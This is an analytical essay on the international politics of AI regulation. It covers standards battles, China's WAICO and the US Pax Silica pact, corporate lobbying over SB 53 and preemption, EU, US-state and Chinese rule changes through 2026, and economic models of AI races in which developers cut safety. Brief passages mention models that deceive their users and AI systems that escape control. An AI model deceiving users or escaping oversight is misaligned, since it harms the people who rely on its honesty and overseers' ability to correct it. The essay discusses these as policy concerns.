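Suppose a law requires hiring software to be accurate, and one company's software judges 97% of all applicants correctly but only 90% of older ones. A standard could reasonably define "accurate" as 95% accuracy overall or as 95% in every age group. The company passes under the first definition. Under the second, it may have to rebuild its product, while a competitor that already tests each group has nothing to change.

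This gives countries and companies a strong reason to send people to committee meetings. Smuha calls international standards bodies "new battlegrounds", where governments promote standards that their own companies already meet. When two of these bodies, ISO and IEC, created a joint subcommittee for AI, China and the United States fought over who would lead it, even though its standards are voluntary. Governments also choose strategically between these bodies. Companies have the most influence in the IEEE, an engineers' association, while states have the most in the ITU, a United Nations agency.

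### Moving to the laxer place

A country that writes strict rules first can also lose business to regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move an activity, or claim to have moved it, to a place with laxer rules. A law that applies only to models trained in the country gives developers a reason to train them elsewhere. If the law applies to every model sold in the country, moving the training doesn't help, and developers have to comply, evade the law or stop selling there.

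Lancieri and colleagues model this as a sequence of moves. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can enforce its rules more aggressively, including against conduct abroad, or tolerate the evasion. Companies that find the rules too burdensome can leave, as Google and Meta did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Companies can also use the threat of leaving to play one country off against another.

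Governments can use privacy and intellectual property rules as well as AI law, according to *AI regulation* (2025), the article in which Lancieri and his co-authors develop the theory. A government might attract developers by letting them train on copyrighted books, for example, or restrict the export of its citizens' data. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can choose the rules that suit them best, but if every country strictly enforces its own, companies have to build separate products and everyone loses some of the benefits of a world market.

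Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries act independently on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively with allies. Their theory organises historical examples without measuring how often each outcome occurs, but it fits events in 2026, when the United States and China each gathered a group of countries around its own approach.

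### China's bid to shape international rules

In 2023, China proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for respecting national sovereignty and developing AI as a public good under the United Nations. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for common technical standards and a central role for the UN. According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang also formally proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

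Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* points out that they included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no member of the G7 or the EU. WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as independent of the UN system, although one of its declared aims is to help the UN play a bigger role.

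WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. By November it had 38 signatories, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but Russia's own decree took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia. At the members' first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

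WAICO's emphasis seems to have shifted since it was proposed. In 2025 a Chinese official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as providing training and technology to developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and supporting the UN. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

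WAICO could spread Chinese standards without passing any rules. If a ministry trains its staff on Chinese models and builds its services around them, it will find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt. Siegmann and Anderljung thought exports could produce this kind of "Beijing effect", but expected it to be weaker than the European one. Governments can also resist it by running a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers and writing their own rules for using it.

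The American counterpart, Pax Silica, concentrates on supply chains. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technologies and infrastructure from "hostile actors" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). None of the ten appears on SESEC's August list of WAICO's 37 members. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings", and China's ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China gives up little by making the invitation, and if the United States accepted, it would be joining a Shanghai-based organisation that China had designed.

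### Companies as rule-writers

A company can put itself in country A's position by writing a policy for its own use and waiting for governments to adopt it. Anthropic published its if-then policy, called a safety framework, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. Two years later California passed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow such frameworks. Companies that already had one had to change relatively little, and they still choose most of what their frameworks contain.

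A company can also gain by asking for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on safety evaluations, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

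Companies also try to choose which government writes the rules. In the United States, a federal law can displace state laws (pre-emption). A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Lancieri and colleagues cite it as a sign that American policy was moving closer to the industry's commercial interests. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty different laws, but the 2025 provision would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

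Some of the money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it considers excessive state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is spending on both sides, which wouldn't happen if all AI companies wanted the same rules.

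### Capture or a wish for common limits?

When a company asks for regulation, one common explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that efforts to regulate AI for safety carry this risk. Lancieri and colleagues also worry about capture, but mainly that companies will win laxer rules. A company could ask for strict rules where they would burden its rivals and lax rules where strict ones would burden the company itself.

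The more charitable explanation is that the company keeps racing only because its rivals might, and wants a law that binds them all. A developer's unwillingness to slow down unless its rivals do is therefore poor evidence that its call for regulation is insincere. Public support for regulation is equally poor evidence of sincerity, since a company trying to capture the regulator would also express it.

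Better evidence comes from what the company does when lawmakers start writing the details. If it supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals, or gives an outside body the power to block its own products, capture is a poor explanation. If it supports only rules that describe what it already does, either explanation fits. It also matters whether the company says the same thing to every government. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. The following May its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Congress to license the most powerful models. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, but a law was much closer in Europe than in the US.

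JCMS describes a subtler version, in which companies lobby foreign governments for European-style rules while trying to weaken their content, as happened with the GDPR. Counting the laws a company has endorsed would miss this. Researchers would need to compare the drafts with the amendments the company asked for, especially those on penalties and on who can inspect its systems.

In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, won several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. We can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its support for SB 53, because the law largely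 required what Anthropic was already doing. Its support for the amended SB 1047 is somewhat better evidence that it wanted to bind itself as well as others, because that bill went further than Anthropic's own promises.

People have more reason to suspect self-interest when the head of a leading company proposes slowing the whole frontier, as Amodei did in 2026. Leaders would keep their customers and spend less on the next model, while the rule stopped challengers from overtaking them. Whether they kept their lead would depend on the kind of limit. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, followers could keep improving until they reached it, so a seven-month lead might disappear in less than a year. A limit on everyone's speed would preserve the current gaps. A licence that only rich companies could afford would help incumbents most, because new competitors might never get started.

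A rule can enrich the companies that asked for it and still prevent a disaster, just as a fire code can help sprinkler manufacturers and still prevent fires. The companies' gains therefore don't show whether the danger is real. Governments can keep the leading companies from writing the tests that their challengers must pass, but this is difficult while those companies employ so many of the people who know how to write such tests.

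## Has competition between governments loosened or tightened their AI rules?

Governments can gain from writing strict AI rules early, but a government that fears losing the race to build AI may drop or delay safety rules so that its developers can move faster. It expects to write the rules from a position of strength once they have an unbeatable lead. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) and argues that the countries that make it all end up less secure.

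### Why the sacrifice might fail

The plan works only if the lead lasts. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private investment. He attributes the narrowing to cheaper computation, the open release of many models and researchers who change jobs. At that pace the gap would have disappeared by May 2025, but Stanford's figure a year later was 2.7%, and Chinese models were still months behind in late 2026. Abiri was right that American leads are short, but they have lasted longer than the trend he cited implied.

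The plan also works only if safety rules slow developers down. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed companies up, but his evidence is mixed. He reports that 67% of companies in a pilot of the American government's risk management framework said it streamlined their reviews. That framework is voluntary, so this is weak evidence about the effect of binding rules. He also notes that European AI investment grew by 80% in 2024, "despite" the AI Act, but none of the Act's duties applied until 2025. His own example from China is evidence against his claim. To show that Chinese developers are regulated too, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months, which is close to the average gap between Chinese and American models.

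Finally, being first has to add more to a country's safety than the missing rules take away. Abiri argues that it doesn't over any period. In the near term, governments need labelling, disclosure and liability rules to limit AI-generated disinformation. Over the next few years, they need to screen orders for synthetic DNA and test whether models help people make biological weapons. If AGI arrives, they may have no chance to correct a system that has escaped control, so the checks have to come before deployment. This reasoning is strongest for accidents and misuse of a country's own models, and weaker for foreign attackers. An American labelling law doesn't bind a Russian propaganda unit that uses a Chinese model, although it can bind the American platforms that carry the results.

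Abiri's title suggests a trap like the one the two coach companies fell into, in which each side drops its precautions because the other might. Much of his evidence suggests instead that governments are making a mistake. If good rules barely slow a country down and make it safer, it should keep them whatever its rival does, and better information might be enough to persuade it. If rules slow it down a lot, its government could understand the danger perfectly and still give them up. Abiri's argument that giving up rules is foolish depends on the slowdown being small, but then he has to explain why so many governments would do it. He points to companies that profit from light regulation and to a human tendency to see contests as more zero-sum than they are.

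### The case for light rules

The opposing view is that somebody will build very powerful AI first, and it should be the more responsible side. Abiri sets out three arguments for this view. First, democracies that reach AGI first can build their values into it before authoritarian governments build in theirs. Second, researchers need the most advanced models to learn how such models fail, so rules that slow development can also slow safety research. Third, a leader's advantage may compound as AI improves itself, whereas safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down loses its position without making the world much safer.

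Abiri answers that models leak, and that a less scrupulous government can copy a system instead of inventing one. One of his examples is wrong. He says the weights of Llama 3 leaked, but Meta published them deliberately. The weights of Meta's original LLaMA did leak in 2023. On research, he says that scientists already have full access to models that deceive their users and still can't fix the problem. He also thinks staged releases and required tests would give scientists better material than a rush does. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because future models may fail in different ways from current ones.

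Neither side can settle how long a lead has to last. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year ahead let a country secure its infrastructure or establish the dominant standards. Supporters of light rules therefore need only a temporary lead at the right moment. They also need the leader to be more responsible than its rivals, which is harder to guarantee if rules helped make it responsible. A democracy that abandons its safety laws to stay ahead would have to rely on its companies' good judgement.

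Both arguments can be checked against what governments do under pressure. If Abiri is right about how widespread the sacrifice is, the governments closest to the frontier should have loosened their rules since 2022, especially their rules on the most capable models.

### The EU postponed some duties and added others

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. In August 2025 developers of general-purpose models had to start documenting new models and publishing summaries of their training data. If a model posed systemic risk, its developer also had to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

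For a year the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rules for high-risk uses were due to begin on the same day. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them. Companies that make hiring software, for example, now have until December 2027, and makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said it wanted to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. It also proposed the delay because the technical standards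 that companies needed in order to comply were late.

The Omnibus also tightened the Act. It prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and a second clause covers child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). On the same day, a grace period ended for generative systems already on the market before August 2026, and their providers must now mark AI-generated output in machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026).

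Companies that break the new ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the images as a form of gender-based violence. Competition with America or China doesn't explain the ban, which followed a scandal in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs.

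### Washington loosened its own rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Abiri quotes the administration as saying that Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". The revocation had less practical effect than its symbolism suggests, because the order had never given officials the power to block a release, and the Commerce Department had not finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine.

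The AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. It told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when allocating AI-related funding. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the American law professors Martin and Kelly argue that the plan makes uncontrolled AGI more likely by encouraging an arms race while weakening regulation at home and abroad. They overstate one point in saying that the plan requires the repeal of state rules that hinder AI. A president can't repeal state laws, and the plan said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" ones.

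The plan also called for safety measures, including government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, research into how models work, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Abiri lists DNA screening among the protections that a racing government would be expected to neglect.

### The attempt to override the states

With little federal law on AI, the administration has mainly targeted state laws. After the proposed ten-year ban on them failed in the Senate, it looked for other ways to get a similar result.

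Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal efforts to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered a special Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The same order denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this. No court had ruled on the commission's theory by the end of November.

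Pressure can change a state's law even if no court strikes it down. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

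Utah came close to passing a frontier safety law, HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican like the president, defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill.

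The argument in Congress has moved towards a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that included a three-year freeze on state laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that in July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

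As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that Trahan proposed a "floor" on 19 November. Under a floor, if federal law required incident reports within 30 days, a state could still insist on 15 days but could no longer allow 60. The original clause would have made the federal rule the maximum as well.

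Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may now advance her version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version, which is still a proposal, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. By early December, the federal government had not replaced Biden's order with anything comprehensive, apart from a voluntary accord with six companies.

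### The states tightened theirs

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much looser than the version legislators passed in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for repeated violations to $3 million. Under the final law, developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

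Other bills concern the people who would check developers' claims. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Illinois lawmakers have a frontier AI bill, SB 315. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, even though CCIA, a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

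State penalties are modest by European standards. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's 3% maximum for general-purpose models would be $300 million for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. Still, California is home to most of the leading American developers, and it regulated them while the federal government was warning that regulation would let China win the race. Fear of falling behind does not always prevent regulation, since California had more to lose than almost any other government.

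### China kept control and promoted AI

China has regulated consumer AI more directly than the United States has. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The services' output must also respect "core socialist values".

Regulators loosened these rules between the draft and the final text. According to Abiri, they dropped a requirement that every service get a licence in advance, along with an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. ChatGPT had appeared only months before, and Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who calls China's approach "strategically lenient". This is probably the best example outside Washington of competition loosening a rule. But Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's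 motives from public statements and successive drafts, because its internal debates are secret.

China's later rules have mostly added duties. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. In July 2026 China brought in rules for human-like services such as companion chatbots. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide.

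China's government has promoted AI just as energetically. A plan from August 2025 aims to have AI agents and devices in use by 2030 across more than 90% of the areas it covers. Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and software. Rules about AI companions or political content don't interfere with these goals, so China can tighten the rules without slowing its most capable developers much. Strict content rules are a poor substitute for a law aimed mainly at catastrophic risks from frontier models, which China doesn't have.

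### Britain's missing bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In June 2025 ministers postponed the bill in favour of a broader one, and by December 2026 they had introduced neither. Abiri attributes the delay to a worry that strict rules might deter investment. Ministers were also stuck in a dispute with musicians and writers over whether developers could train on copyrighted work, an issue that had little to do with the safety of frontier models.

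Britain is a useful case because it would not appear in a list of new laws. A government can give up regulation by never passing it, which leaves no repeal to notice.

### The changes side by side

The table lists the main changes and Britain's delay. "Partly" means officials mentioned leadership, competitiveness or investment among other reasons. "Both" means frontier safety and other harms.

| Date | Change | Looser or stricter | Subject | Did officials name foreign competition as a reason? |
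|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China issues generative AI rules | Stricter, but looser than the draft | Other harms | No |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order | Stricter | Both | Partly |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Stricter | Both | Partly |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | Both | Yes |
| June 2025 | UK puts off its frontier bill | No change | Frontier safety | Partly |
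| July 2025 | US publishes its AI Action Plan | Mostly looser | Both | Yes |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Stricter | Frontier safety | No |
| December 2025 | Trump orders challenges to state laws | Looser, if they succeed | Both | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Stricter | Frontier safety | No |
| May 2026 | Colorado rewrites its AI Act | Looser | Other harms | No |
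| July 2026 | China's rules on human-like AI take effect | Stricter | Other harms | No |
| July 2026 | EU postpones high-risk duties | Looser | Other harms | Partly |
| August 2026 | EU gains powers over general-purpose models | Stricter | Both | No |
| December 2026 | EU ban on "nudification" takes effect | Stricter | Other harms | No |

Eight of the changes made rules stricter and five made them looser. These totals mean little by themselves, because the changes differ in importance and two of the stricter ones come from the same European law. Officials clearly cited foreign competition as a reason for three changes, all of which loosened rules and came from the Trump administration. These three are good evidence of how one government justifies its policy, but they are poor evidence that competition makes governments in general deregulate.

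Competition has also not, so far, produced the wholesale sacrifice of frontier safety that Abiri describes. At the start of 2023 no government had a binding law aimed at catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. By December 2026 a developer that sold its models in California and the EU had to publish its precautions, report serious incidents and, in the EU, submit to government testing if the Commission demanded it. These rules may be too weak, and they might have been stronger without competition.

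### Competition and its alibis

Politicians can cite China sincerely and still have other reasons for their positions. Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Someone who dislikes such regulations for reasons unrelated to China could say the same thing.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is easier to explain by ideology. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, so alarm about R1 can't have been the cause. A general fear of China may have contributed, but the Biden administration faced the same rival and chose to regulate.

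Cost explains the EU's delay better than a wish to help its developers catch up with American and Chinese ones. The EU could have helped them by relaxing the duties on general-purpose models, but it left those in place. Instead, it postponed rules for users of AI, such as employers and hospitals, who were waiting for late standards. Competitiveness still mattered in Brussels, but the concern was about costs for European companies of every kind.

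American businesses also object to the cost of following many different state laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. Even if the figure were right, the argument would be about domestic growth and would apply just as well if China had no AI industry.

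At a panel in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued for consistent rules across all fifty states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia replied that states had stepped in because Congress had failed to act, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Lobbying helps explain why proposals like the three-year freeze keep returning, though CCIA's lobbying failed in the Senate and in Connecticut.

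The evidence that light rules help a country stay ahead is also weak. American models have led since 2023, both while Biden's order was in force and after Trump revoked it. The order mainly required reports, so revoking it was unlikely to speed up developers much. Nobody can tell from this how a strict licensing law would have affected the American lead.

The next Congress may help show whether party or competition with China better explains the loosening of AI rules in 2025, because Democrats will control it while the rivalry continues. If they agree to weaken state frontier laws and cite that rivalry as their reason, competition will look more important than it does now. If they pass strong federal minimum standards, the loosening will look more like the choice of one administration. They would need help from Republicans to pass those standards. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate,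 where most bills need 60 votes to advance, and at least 259 in the House, where overriding a presidential veto could take 290.

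## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety?

Developers decide for themselves how much to do about safety beyond what the law requires. Several people who run leading AI companies say the technology could be catastrophic, yet they keep building it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be so hard to reach.

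Executives who say they fear disaster may not mean it. But economists and philosophers have also built models in which developers sincerely fear a disaster and cut safety anyway. In some, a developer cuts safety because it dreads a rival's success, and in others because its own restraint would hardly make anyone safer.

### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The losing teams never finish, so the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

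A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, this rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by doing it.

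Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, consider what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to a rival with the same precautions is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team's expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
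3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to be safe. This costs it ε/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, a team never gains more than it loses by cutting safety, so every team chooses complete safety (*s* = 1). Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

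With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each team has an expected payoff of 0.375 but would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. The gain from cutting safety is unchanged, but each team now expects to win only one time in five, so it suffers from its own carelessness less often.

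### What knowledge and enmity do to the risk

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but nobody else's, chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, *s* = *x*/2, so a team with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.7 and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take bigger risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The most capable team still wins, but the average risk of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], which is 50% in this example when µ = 1.5.

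If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below *s*. It would then get slightly less than *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the second team wouldn't gain by overtaking, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two teams is about 52%.

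The table gives the risk of disaster when µ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, it removes the risk entirely, because µ is now greater than *en*. In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but that isn't a general argument for secrecy.

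Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only unusually weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real companies. But in the model, a developer that fears disaster cuts safety only if it also minds someone else succeeding. If *e* is zero, every team chooses complete safety, however many rivals it has.

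Some evidence suggests that the heads of AI companies do mind if a rival wins. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) describes a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. According to Cowen, each believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and each sincerely thinks the world would be better off if his own company won. If so, enmity can come from altruism as well as from greed. This is one economist's reading of one book, though, and a CEO can distrust a rival without thinking the rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe.

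Cowen would like all the leading companies to finish roughly level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a near tie that everyone can see is the most dangerous situation, because the leader's margin, Δ, is close to zero and the leader can take hardly any precautions without losing the lead. Cowen's hope makes more sense if the market can support several winners, which the model rules out.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

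*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. If a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

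Beyond a critical number of firms, the risk is so high that AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026, the policy school where two of the three economists work).

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the other firm, while each firm loses 200 if there is a disaster. Building AGI is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below one in three. At a risk of 20%, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, but at 40% it is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

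Suppose the risk of disaster is 35% if one firm races alone and 40% if two firms race, because each hurries the other. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm races | −50 | −5 |
| This firm stays out | −70 | 0 |

Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm is racing, the other gives up an expected gain of 30 from the prize (half of 0.6 × 100) by dropping out, and reduces its expected loss from a disaster by only 10, from 80 to 70. Dropping out would be better only if it brought the risk of disaster below 25%.

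This example is a stag hunt, unlike Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race. Neither firm would start racing alone, since that is worth −5, but once both are racing, neither wants to be the only one to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, in which firms choose when to deploy AGI. Each firm faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether it leads or follows, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares the two. The paper concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter firms from racing. It also cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that people become more impatient as the risk of an existential catastrophe rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

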